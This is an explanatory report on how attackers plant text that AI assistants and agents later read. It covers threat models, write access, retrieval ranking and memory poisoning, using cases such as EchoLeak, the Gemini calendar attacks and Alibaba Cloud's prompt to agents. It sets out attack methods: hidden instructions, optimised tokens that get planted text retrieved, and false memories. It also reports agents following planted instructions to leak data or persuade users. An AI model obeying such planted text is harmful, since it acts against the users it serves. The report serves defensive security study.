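# Manipulating what AI systems read: attacker capabilities and threat models

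## How outside text reaches an AI system

Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on large language models, programs that produce text one small unit at a time, based on the text before it. Training gives a model general knowledge, but not the contents of this morning's email or a particular company's travel rules. Developers therefore connect their assistants to mailboxes, file stores, chat workspaces and the web. Many assistants can also send messages, edit files or run programs, and developers usually call these agents.

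Each of these connections brings in text written by someone other than the user. An attacker can try to change the assistant's answers or actions by putting text where the assistant will read it, without needing an account on the assistant or a stolen password.

In a hypothetical attack, a company assistant can read an employee's mail, the firm's shared files, its workplace chat and the web, and can send mail for the employee. When the employee asks how to claim travel expenses, the attacker wants the assistant to point to a false form that collects bank details. The assistant's set-up is ordinary. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and attached content among the sources for its Copilot assistant, and states in its technical documentation that Copilot uses the organisational data that the individual user can access.

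### What goes into a context

Software around the model collects text from sources such as the mailbox or the file store and passes it to the model with the question. The model has no standing connection to those sources. Everything it receives at that moment is its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that go into a model when it generates output. Many systems also include images.

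The text a model reads comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, with standing instructions on the assistant's job and limits and usually a description of each tool the model may call. The user types a request. The software adds earlier turns of the conversation, document excerpts that seem relevant, tool results, and notes from earlier sessions.

An agent's context also grows while the agent works. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt. The software appends the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, a request that the software run an operation such as a mail search. The software runs the tool, appends the result, and sends the longer context back to the model, repeating this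 until the model produces a final answer. The employee's short question about expenses might lead the agent to search mail, then open a shared file, then visit a web page, and the text from all three would be in the context when the model writes its reply.

By then the question is only a small part of what the system reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical budget for an agent's context, with 10–15% for the system prompt and 20–30% for retrieved documents. These are planning figures, not measurements, but they give other people's documents about twice as much space as the developer's instructions. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that the context of a single exchange may be mostly static, while software keeps reassembling, compressing and extending an agent's context.

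Stored memory lets outside text affect an agent days after the agent reads it. The agent writes notes to a file outside its context, and the software loads them later. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had to save such notes by hand, but according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the agent now saves them automatically. A web page that the agent reads on Monday can therefore shape a note that the software loads on Friday.

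### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its whole context as one continuous sequence of tokens, even though the developer's instructions ought to count for more than a sentence in a stranger's email. Developers mark the parts with role tags, short labels that assign each stretch of text to the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags also indicate priority, with system instructions ranked above the user's, and that a tool's output should supply information but not instructions. OpenAI publishes a ranking of this kind, called the Chain of Command, which gives different levels of authority to instructions from the company, developers and users.

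Developers train their models to respect the ranking, and the training often works. But this is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism stops a model from following an instruction that came from a tool. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses in these applications to data and instructions sharing one channel, which lets an attacker send instructions through the part meant for data.

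In SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates to the 1990s, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command and runs it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for the equivalent attack on language models. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a text for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its instructions and print a phrase the writer had chosen. Willison attributed this to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into one string.

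Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass data separately so that the engine never runs it as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 had concluded that current architectures make it extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database engine distinguishes code from data, while a language model only ever predicts the next token. David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker manipulates into using authority the attacker lacks, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely. This is a judgement based on how present models work rather than a proof, but it is why David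 C advises engineers to limit the damage from an attack as well as its likelihood.

### Retrieval and live reading

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was also the user. Planted text reaches someone else's assistant only if the software fetches it, either from an index prepared beforehand or by reading the source live.

Software builds a retrieval index before anyone asks a question. It copies documents from each source and splits them into pieces, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model, smaller than the one that writes the answers, turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the pieces and their vectors in the index. When the employee asks about travel expenses, an embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The software compares it with the stored vectors, commonly by cosine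 similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way), and passes only the K most similar pieces to the model that writes the answer. The developer chooses K. If K is 5 and the index holds 200,000 pieces, the model receives only 5 of them.

This basic comparison measures only similarity of meaning, not who wrote a piece or whether it is true, so a planted paragraph about travel claims is ranked by the same standard as the finance department's own page. Splitting documents into pieces also helps the attacker, who needs only one piece to rank highly and doesn't have to make the rest of the document convincing.

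Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems retrieve pieces of text and feed them to a model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation, and the final response. It also sorts research papers by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 begin by putting malicious content into the collection before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence papers work mainly at that point. These counts reflect what researchers find interesting and cannot show how often real attackers do the same, but they suggest that most proposed defences try to catch malicious text after it has entered the collection.

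Live reading needs no index. The model calls a tool that fetches the current version of a file, mailbox or web page, and the result goes into the context. Anthropic describes agents that keep only short references, such as file paths and web links, and load the content "just in time". Live reading is slower than searching an index but avoids stale copies, and some products combine the two. For linking outside data to Copilot, Microsoft offers synced connectors, which copy content into an index on a recurring schedule, and federated connectors, which query the source at the time of the request.

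An attacker's timing depends on whether the system reads a synced copy of a source or the live page. An attacker who plants text in a synced source has to wait for the next sync, and the copy can remain after the original is deleted, until the index is updated. With live reading, the attacker can change a page until just before the assistant opens it. In that case, what the assistant reads depends on which searches it runs and which results it opens, and text on one page can affect which page it opens next.

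### Indirect prompt injection

In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues connected the shared channel with the fetching of outside text in *Not what you've signed up for*. They coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions in content that a system will later read, so that it follows them while working for someone else.

To test the idea, the researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI models. It had tools similar to those in the expenses example, and could search, open web pages, read and send mail, look up contacts and keep notes. In one demonstration, an email with planted instructions led the assistant to forward the message to people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read it. In another, the assistant copied part of the planted text into its memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it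 to look up the previous conversation, and then it followed the planted instructions again.

The researchers also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Text invisible to human visitors steered it. In one session, the chatbot got a tester posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then pressed the tester to follow a link. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain prompts, but it did not block the same prompts when they came from a page.

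Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on models that developers have long since replaced, and they did not estimate how often such attacks succeed. Most of the demonstrations also did not test whether planted text would reach the model, because the mock tools delivered content the researchers had prepared and, in the Bing tests, the planted page was already open. Their trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was closer to ordinary use because the product's own rules determined which snippets the model received. Injection was possible in that trial, but it was very sensitive to the surrounding code and became much less effective inside larger applications.

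### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers make such differences explicit in a threat model, which lists the assets to protect, the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and what the analysis leaves out.

In the expenses example, the assets are the accuracy of the answer, the privacy of the employee's mail and files, and the power to send mail in the employee's name. NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy, and bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. The false form is an integrity attack. The assistant keeps working and gives the employee a fluent reply that serves the attacker.

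An attacker may know everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters, or almost nothing. Someone outside the company is near the low end. They can't see the system prompt, the index or the employee's exact words, but they can guess that someone will eventually ask about travel claims. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks on a whole family of future ones, and 31 of their 64 attack papers are of the broader kind. Choi and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the format in which the agent lays out its data, arguing that attackers can recover it in practice.

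NIST uses the term resource control for the ability to modify documents, web pages and other material that a system takes in while running. Choi and colleagues define the attacker narrowly, as someone who can write to outside resources that the agent later retrieves but cannot alter the agent, the system prompt or the user's request. In this model, the tools, mail service and websites all work as they should. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls this an external position. It also distinguishes attacks that end in one interaction from those that persist across many, which matters once the assistant keeps a memory.

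This threat model excludes two related attacks. In the first, which NIST calls a direct prompting attack, a malicious user types the harmful prompt, which requires access to the system. In this threat model, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The second is training data poisoning, in which someone adds altered samples to the data developers use to build a model, changing its parameters for everyone who uses it afterwards. Planted text like that in the expenses example does not change the model's parameters. It stops having an effect when it no longer enters any context, although a copy in memory can keep bringing it back.

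Within these limits, every attack has to meet three conditions. The attacker needs write access, which is the ability to make text of their choosing appear in a source the system reads. An email to the employee may be enough. The planted text then needs selection, meaning that the software places it in the context when the employee asks about expenses. Finally, the text needs influence, meaning that it changes the answer so that the reply gives the attacker's form instead of the finance department's. An instruction aimed at the assistant might achieve this. False evidence, such as a statement that claims have moved to a new address, might also achieve it without containing any instruction to detect.

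Because each condition depends on the one before, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{selection} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{influence} \mid \text{write, selection})$$

Suppose the attacker's email is sure to arrive, enters the context for one in ten questions about expenses, and changes the answer in half of those cases. The attack then succeeds for 5% of expenses questions, but a test that measures influence alone would give a success rate of 50%. Ye and colleagues, for instance, had their agent summarise the web page that held the planted text, so their success rates measure only what happens after selection, not how often an attacker's text would reach that stage.

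## Who can write to what the system reads

The first factor in that product, the chance that the attacker can write to a source, is often close to one. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can write to their mailbox by sending a message.

Write access is separate from read access, which lets someone see what a source holds. A stranger who emails the employee adds one message to the mailbox but can't open the others, and may never learn whether the assistant used the text. Write access also doesn't require an account on the AI system or control of its software, which would let someone rewrite the system prompt or change how the tools behave. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, assumes an attacker who can add text to one tool result, once, and cannot change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

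Getting this access is usually legal and free, because emailing a company or posting a review is ordinary use of a service. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia points out that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for conventional security tools to find.

A writer can still use their access unlawfully. Using a form to steal bank details is fraud however the form reaches the employee. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI model reading it to agree with him. He was entitled to file a motion, but the judge sanctioned him for the concealed message. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that he lost his electronic filing privileges even though the court said it did not use AI to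 review filings.

The forms of write access differ in what they cost and in what the writer has to prove about their identity.

| Form of write access | Example | Cost | Authentication the writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source open to anyone | Email, blog comment, support ticket | Minutes | None, or a free account |
| Writer's own site or document | Web page, résumé, court filing | Nothing, or the price of a domain name | Usually none |
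| Membership of a shared space | Post in the company's chat workspace | An invitation, a job or a stolen password | A member's login |
| One field only | Calendar title, file name, commit message | Minutes | Varies: none for a calendar invitation, a login for a shared drive |
| Takeover of a trusted source | Lapsed domain, hijacked software package | A registration fee, or the effort of a break-in | The source's own credentials, which the attacker now holds |
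| The service provider | Error message from a cloud service | Nothing extra | None, since the provider is the party others authenticate |
| The system's own memory | False note that the assistant saves | One text that the system reads | None, since the system does the writing |

### Strangers, members and single fields

Some sources are meant to take in text from strangers. A support desk has to accept tickets from people it doesn't know, so an assistant that reads the queue reads whatever anyone sends. One such message may be enough. Smith cites EchoLeak, a flaw since fixed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a single unopened email could make the assistant leak data. Microsoft (2026) notes that reputable websites often have comment sections and forums, so a stranger's text can also appear under the name of a business the assistant has reason to trust.

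People who publish their own document control every word of it, but somebody else needs a reason to read it, as an employer does with a job application. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Mohan Zhang and co-authors searched 196,682 real résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing hidden text meant for AI screening software. In validation, 86.1% of flagged résumés were true cases, which suggests that about 1,750 of the 2,030 were real, though the method will also have missed some. Search Engine Journal reports that more than 90% of the injections were hidden blocks of keywords with no command.

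Applicants also don't have to compete for a place in the top K, because screening software has to process every résumé it receives. The same is true of academic manuscripts that reviewers give to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to give favourable reviews in preprints by researchers at 14 institutions. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin later planted instructions in 100 real papers and gave them directly to ChatGPT and Gemini, as a careless reviewer would. According to Search Engine Journal, attempts to steer either chatbot towards a positive review succeeded more than 98% of the time.

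The login on a chat workspace or shared drive keeps out strangers, but not guests, contractors or outsiders using a member's stolen password. The 2024 attack on Slack AI needed only a post from an ordinary member. In a large company, thousands of people may be able to edit a page that the assistant treats as the company's own. Kasabji counts sources that many people can modify among the riskiest.

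Control of a single field in a record, such as the title of a calendar entry, can be enough for an attack, because software often copies titles and file names into the context along with the content. In August 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents. Gemini read the planted instructions when the user asked for a summary of the day's schedule. When the user later typed a common courtesy such as "thanks", Gemini opened the windows or turned on the boiler in a real apartment. The researchers had told Google six months earlier, and Google added defences, including user confirmation for sensitive actions, before they published.

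### Code, tool descriptions and trusted sources that change

Code contains text that a computer ignores when it runs the program, such as the comments programmers write to explain their work to each other. A model reads those comments too. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes hidden instructions that the company's researchers found in March 2026 in scripts customers had uploaded to run on its network. The instructions were aimed at Cloudflare's AI-based abuse detection. The researchers then planted text posing as safety notices to AI in scripts they already knew to be malicious, to measure how far it changed various models' verdicts.

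Anyone can publish a code repository (a project's files and the history of changes to them). On many public projects, a stranger can also propose a change, writing its title and its commit message, a short note describing the change. Only the maintainers decide which changes enter the official code, but an agent asked to review new proposals also reads the ones they reject. The author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, since Git, the usual program for tracking changes, lets people enter any name. The documented attacks that Chu maps include one on GitHub Copilot in which a project file led to an attacker's code running on the programmer's machine.

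Tools also add text to an agent's context. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a program called a server offers the agent a list of tools, each with a name and a description in ordinary language. The agent's software loads these descriptions into the context, and the model uses them to choose a tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026) defines tool poisoning as an attack that puts instructions in a description. The agent takes the instructions for part of the tool's specification and may then misuse a different, legitimate tool, for instance to send out a password. The attacker's text gets into the context easily, because the description can be loaded as soon as the user connects the server, before anyone calls the tool.

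The person who approves a tool may not see the same text as the model. *MCP-38* (2026) lists ways to hide instructions, including zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Other tool descriptions openly advertise the tool as the most accurate or the best for every task, so that the model favours it over a safer one.

An approved source can also change after its review. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains that MCP cannot pin a tool description to a fixed version, so a server that passes an audit one month can offer different text the next. Similarly, if a company lets a domain name lapse, anyone can register it for the usual fee, and every internal page that still links to it will point the assistant to the new owner's text.

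A hijacked software package can give an attacker more than write access. In the Postmark incident, which Chu also covers, a tool server for sending email copied users' messages to an outsider. The server's code did this without having to influence a model, so the attacker had control of software. If the same server had returned a misleading sentence for the model to read, that would have been write access. Chu therefore treats someone who compromises a component as a supply-chain attacker, separate from one who can only plant content.

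### When the provider writes the text

A service provider can write text that any agent using the service will read. On 1 December 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud had answered an AI agent's routine queries with instructions addressed to the agent.

A developer had been using version 3.3.4 of Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool on a Mac to look up storage, servers, databases and bills. After about an hour of normal use, many of the calls began to fail, and some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text was written as if it came from an analysis proxy that needed the client to identify itself. The requested details included the computer's login name, the email address used for Git commits, the public IP address, the address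 of the project's code repository, and the agent's name, model, task, operating instructions, limits and tools. The queries did not require any of this information, and the developer did not send it.

The text could have come from a tampered copy of the tool or from someone intercepting the connection. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, the digital credential that shows a program it has reached the real owner of a domain. The certificate was valid, and the Mac had no added certificate that would have let an intermediary rewrite the traffic. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the text also appeared in a different client as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Changing the version number in that string made the text disappear. These results suggest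 the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems, but the tests were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the text was its own. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the task's environment. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use and said it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. Frequent calls do not fully explain the text, because a single request with the right identifier brought it back. The earlier hour of heavy use may have caused the developer's account to be flagged, but nobody has established that. No published evidence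 shows that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

Every authentication check in this case correctly passed, but a certificate only establishes who sent a message, not whether a cloud company's error message should be able to tell an agent to report its owner's email address. Alibaba Cloud's servers could not read the developer's configuration files, but the agent could, so being able to write to the agent's context might have given the company a way to read files on the developer's machine. An agent that assumed, as Choi and colleagues do, that tools and services behave as they should would have had no reason to distrust the error message.

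The request stood out because it had nothing to do with the developer's queries. A provider with something to sell can write text that fits the user's task much better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, using proactive agents, which suggest options and next steps without being told to each time. The attacker is a provider that can write only the material attached to its own product. It can't see the user's private information, alter the public facts about any product, or change the agent's tools and permissions.

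The provider's text gives the agent up to three general directions: to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, to connect it with what the agent knows about the user, and to offer help with next steps. The text contains no user details, so the agent adds them from notes and preferences it already has permission to read.

Wang and colleagues built 24 families of test tasks, such as travel and software purchases, and gave each two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for 144 cases per condition. In each case the agent compared three products. They ran the cases in three existing test environments for proactive agents, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six different models playing the user. A case counted as a success if the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product.

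Compared with neutral text, having all three directions in place raised the rate at which users chose the product from 9.5% to 86.9% in the first environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in the second and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third. The rate rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model.

Linking the product to the user's circumstances had the largest effect. With GPT-5 playing both roles in the first environment, keeping the product in focus raised the rate from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding the personal link raised it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help without that link lowered it to 34.0%. In a follow-up, simulated users reviewed saved proposals from 43 cases and accepted 55.8% of the plain ones. Roughly doubling the length of these proposals raised acceptance only to 60.5%, while users accepted 90.7% of shorter proposals that correctly matched the product to the user. They rejected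 every proposal that described the wrong configuration.

The researchers also tried conversations of up to five exchanges, in which the provider wanted the user to agree to a real burden, such as an unpaid responsibility. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%, or from two to six of the 25 tasks.

These rates are weak evidence of how often real people would give in, since every user was a model and the product always met the user's basic requirements. They also cover only cases where the agent is already comparing the provider's product with two others. But the design does show that an attacker needs to know very little. A provider with no read access still got personalised persuasion because the agent did the personalising.

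### Memory as write access by proxy

An attacker who cannot write to an agent's memory can sometimes get the agent to do it. Suppose an attacker who can write only to a web page uses it to claim that the company has moved its expenses form. If the employee's assistant reads the page and saves the claim as a note, the attacker's text is now in the assistant's memory.

*MemoryDojo* sets out the process in two steps. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ the record of that session, including whatever the tools returned. When the session ends, the system updates its memory:

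$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before the next session it retrieves the part of memory that seems relevant to the new task $x_{t+1}$:

$$c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

The attacker changes one tool result in one $\tau_t$. The update $U$ can then carry the attacker's text, or a summary of it, into every later state of memory. The attacker needs no further access, as long as at least one session follows.

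*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) splits the attack into writing, retrieval and use, and counts it as a success only if all three stages succeed. The stored note doesn't have to repeat the planted text, as long as it keeps the meaning the attacker wanted. Software that writes memories often shortens or rewords what it reads, so a search for the original sentence may find nothing, which makes the attack harder to trace.

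Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether planted documents, web pages and code repositories could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. Assistants using GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8% of cases, and those using Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. These rates cover only the first of the attack's three steps, in tests where the assistant had already opened the planted material.

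A single stored note can have many chances to work. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the system stores the note, $p_r$ the probability that it retrieves the note in a given later session, and $p_u$ the probability that the note then changes the outcome. If later sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ of them is

$$p_w\left(1-(1-p_r\,p_u)^n\right)$$

With hypothetical probabilities of 0.95 for storage, 0.1 for retrieval and 0.5 for use, the attack succeeds in any one later session less than 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one success over 20 sessions is about 61%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly notes that ordinary prompt injection needs the planted text in the context each time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. It adds that defences looking for malicious instructions miss planted text that contains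 no recognisable instruction. Chu notes that monitoring is also difficult because storing the note looks like a normal memory write, using it looks like a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

Some memory attacks require more than write access to an outside source. Chu reports a 98.2% success rate for MINJA, which injects false memories through queries alone. The attacker must be able to query the agent, which makes them a user of the system rather than an outsider who plants text for it to read.

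Companies already use memory poisoning for marketing. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these links carried a second request, to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, they found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) described the technique as currently legal.

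Clicking such a button puts the company's words where the user would normally type. The model therefore receives them with the user's authority, which is higher than a web page's, so the attacker doesn't have to get the model to treat text on a web page as an instruction.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many memories they changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Kasabji's view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely is compatible with these findings, because the 31 companies were seeking customers rather than passwords.

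### Two hard cases

Write access is harder to define when the victim helps deliver the attacker's text. Suppose the employee downloads a PDF with hidden instructions and uploads it to the assistant. The attacker never touched the assistant or any source connected to it, but the attacker's words still entered the context, through the upload instead of a sync or a web search. The attacker therefore had write access, but with a probability below one, because it depended on the upload. In some settings that probability is high. Smith argues that the person most likely to run a litigant's document through AI is the opposing solicitor, who has to work through the litigant's pleadings and witness statements.

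The same reasoning applies when an attacker persuades someone to paste a prepared prompt into an assistant. It does not apply when someone believes an attacker's lie and then asks the assistant a question in their own words, because none of the attacker's text reaches the system.

People with write access can also mislead an assistant by accident. Suppose someone in the finance department misreads a memo and puts the wrong address for expense claims on an internal page. The assistant may then give the same wrong answer that an attacker would have wanted. Write access is a capability regardless of motive, but this employee isn't an attacker because they didn't choose the falsehood for its effect.

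If the colleague got the wrong address from an attacker's convincing email, the cases overlap, because the attacker has again written to the page indirectly, this time through a person instead of a memory system. As with memory, the wording may have changed while the meaning survived. The page's edit history will show a trusted employee who had permission to edit it, and a filter that looks for instructions will find an ordinary sentence about where to send a form.

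## Getting planted text retrieved

The software may copy an attacker's email into the retrieval index within minutes of its arrival, but the model still hasn't received it. Only the top K pieces for each question reach it, and the rest of the index has no effect on the answer. Planted text can therefore sit in an index for months without entering any context. It can also enter the context for one question and miss it for the next, because selection depends on what the user asks and on what else the index holds. (When an assistant searches the web live, a search engine's ranking does much of this work instead.)

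### The score to beat

When a system ranks pieces by cosine similarity alone, a single inequality decides selection. Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the question's vector and $\mathbf{p}$ the planted piece's vector. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Let $s_K(\mathbf{q})$ be the K-th highest score that any legitimate piece gets for the same question. A single planted piece enters the context only if

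$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) > s_K(\mathbf{q})$$

When a system retrieves the K best matches for a query, a planted piece of text only has to match better than the K-th best legitimate piece, whose place it then takes.

Suppose the employee asks how to claim travel expenses, K is 5, and the attacker has sent two emails. The scores in this table are made up for illustration.

| Piece in the index | Illustrative score | In the context? |
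|---|---|---|
| Finance department's page on claims | 0.82 | Yes |
| Company travel policy | 0.79 | Yes |
| Planted email B, a note on claiming travel expenses | 0.77 | Yes |
| Finance's email reply to an earlier question | 0.75 | Yes |
| Guide for new staff | 0.72 | Yes |
| Memo on mileage rates | 0.70 | No |
| Chat about a conference trip | 0.66 | No |
| Planted email A, an order to the assistant | 0.41 | No |

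Without the attacker's emails, the memo on mileage rates would take the fifth and last place with a score of 0.70, so an email must score above 0.70 to be retrieved. Email A orders the assistant to recommend the false form but doesn't mention travel or expenses, and it scores far below that. Email B, a short note about claiming travel expenses that gives the false form's address, comes third and displaces the memo. If the employee had asked about the meal allowance in Lyon, every score would be different, and email B might not have been retrieved either.

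An attacker who plants several documents can push more of the relevant ones out of the top results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added documents containing the user's question to two small scientific and medical collections. In the scientific collection, a single planted document per question always reached the top ten. Planting five instead of one reduced the share of questions with at least one relevant document still in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%.

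### Ten extra tokens

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often planted text clears this threshold when the attacker knows little about the system. The attacker has a target question in mind and can add one item to the collection, but can't see the other documents or any model's internal parameters. The attacker can also send text to the embedding model and get the text's vector back, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.

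The researchers divide the planted text into two parts. One carries the attacker's goal, such as an order to the assistant. The other is a short run of tokens that only brings the whole text closer to the question. To find these tokens, a program generates many random sequences, scores how close each one brings the planted text to the question, and makes tokens from the best sequences more likely in the next round. This technique, called the cross-entropy method, is long established and needs no access to the embedding model's parameters.

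The test used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks, ranging from a few thousand documents to 8.8 million. It used 100 questions per collection and one planted text per question, which contained an order to answer "Yes" whatever the user asked. Without the extra tokens, the planted text never reached the top five results in any collection. With three extra tokens, it reached the top five for 28.4% of questions on average, rising to 63.0% with five tokens and 94.1% with ten.

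Chang and colleagues describe this as near-100% retrieval. That is accurate for eight of the 11 collections, where the rate with ten tokens was above 97%. The rate was 74% on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, and 77.5% on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments. The size of a collection made no visible difference, but the score of the fifth-best legitimate document did. On MS MARCO, that score averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed, consistent with the inequality.

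The main tests used one embedding model on 11 collections. The researchers then tried eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud, on one collection of finance questions. The planted text reached the top five results every time with seven of the models and 90% of the time with OpenAI's. Larger and newer models were no safer. The researchers did not test every model on every collection.

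The attack is cheap. Finding the tokens for one question took at most 150,000 requests to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's service and up to $0.76 with Alibaba Cloud's. At the lower price, an attacker could prepare for a hundred likely questions for about $21, although each question would need its own planted text.

Unoptimised text never reached the top five when it was a bare instruction unrelated to the question, like email A. False evidence is easier to get retrieved because a false answer to a question is already on the right subject. In a separate experiment in the full version of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, false statements with no added tokens reached the top five for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches) and 100% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. An attacker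 who writes a plausible note about expense claims may therefore need no optimisation.

### What the attacker must know

An attacker can usually guess the question more easily than the other two things that determine selection. For example, someone will eventually ask how to claim expenses, though perhaps not in the words the attacker expects. The EchoLeak email covered many subjects to allow for this uncertainty.

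Sung and colleagues tested how much of a question an attacker needs to know to get planted text retrieved. They planted five documents per question, each containing the whole question or only some of its words, and counted a success if any of the five reached the top ten results. Their search combined keyword matching with a simple form of matching by meaning. On 162 longer questions, each with at least eight meaningful words, two randomly chosen words were enough 39.5% of the time, and four were enough 89.5% of the time. These rates are high partly because any of the five documents could take any of the ten places. Even so, an attacker who knows only some of a question's words, and not which ones matter most, can often get text into the context.

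Some researchers have proposed rewording each question before the search as a defence. To test this, Chang and colleagues had another model write five paraphrases of every question. In most collections the rate at which planted text reached the top five fell by less than 10%, but on a collection of COVID-19 research it dropped to about 44%. When they chose the extra tokens to suit several paraphrases at once, the attack recovered in every collection, even for paraphrases they had not used to choose the tokens.

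The embedding model is harder to guess, and a wrong guess can ruin the attack. Tokens chosen with OpenAI's model worked for 74% of questions on average across the eight models, but tokens chosen with any of the other seven worked on OpenAI's for at most 30% of questions. Chang and colleagues conclude that attackers probably need some knowledge of the target's embedding model, or a good guess.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) found something similar with 156,777 documents from a network security company. Texts tuned for other collections and a different embedding model failed in all three scenarios, while texts tuned with the company's actual model ranked first or second in all three, though this is a very small test. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports better transfer: planted documents reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on systems the attacker had not tuned them for. All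 of these attackers had to compete with relevant documents, but they differed in how much text they could change, which probably explains some of the gap.

An attacker can also get planted text retrieved by repeating the question in it, which requires no knowledge of the embedding model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to plant false answers. When Chang and colleagues repeated the method with a single document per question, the document reached the top five at least 97% of the time on all three collections. The method did much worse for instructions unrelated to the question, working only about 20% of the time on ArguAna, for instance.

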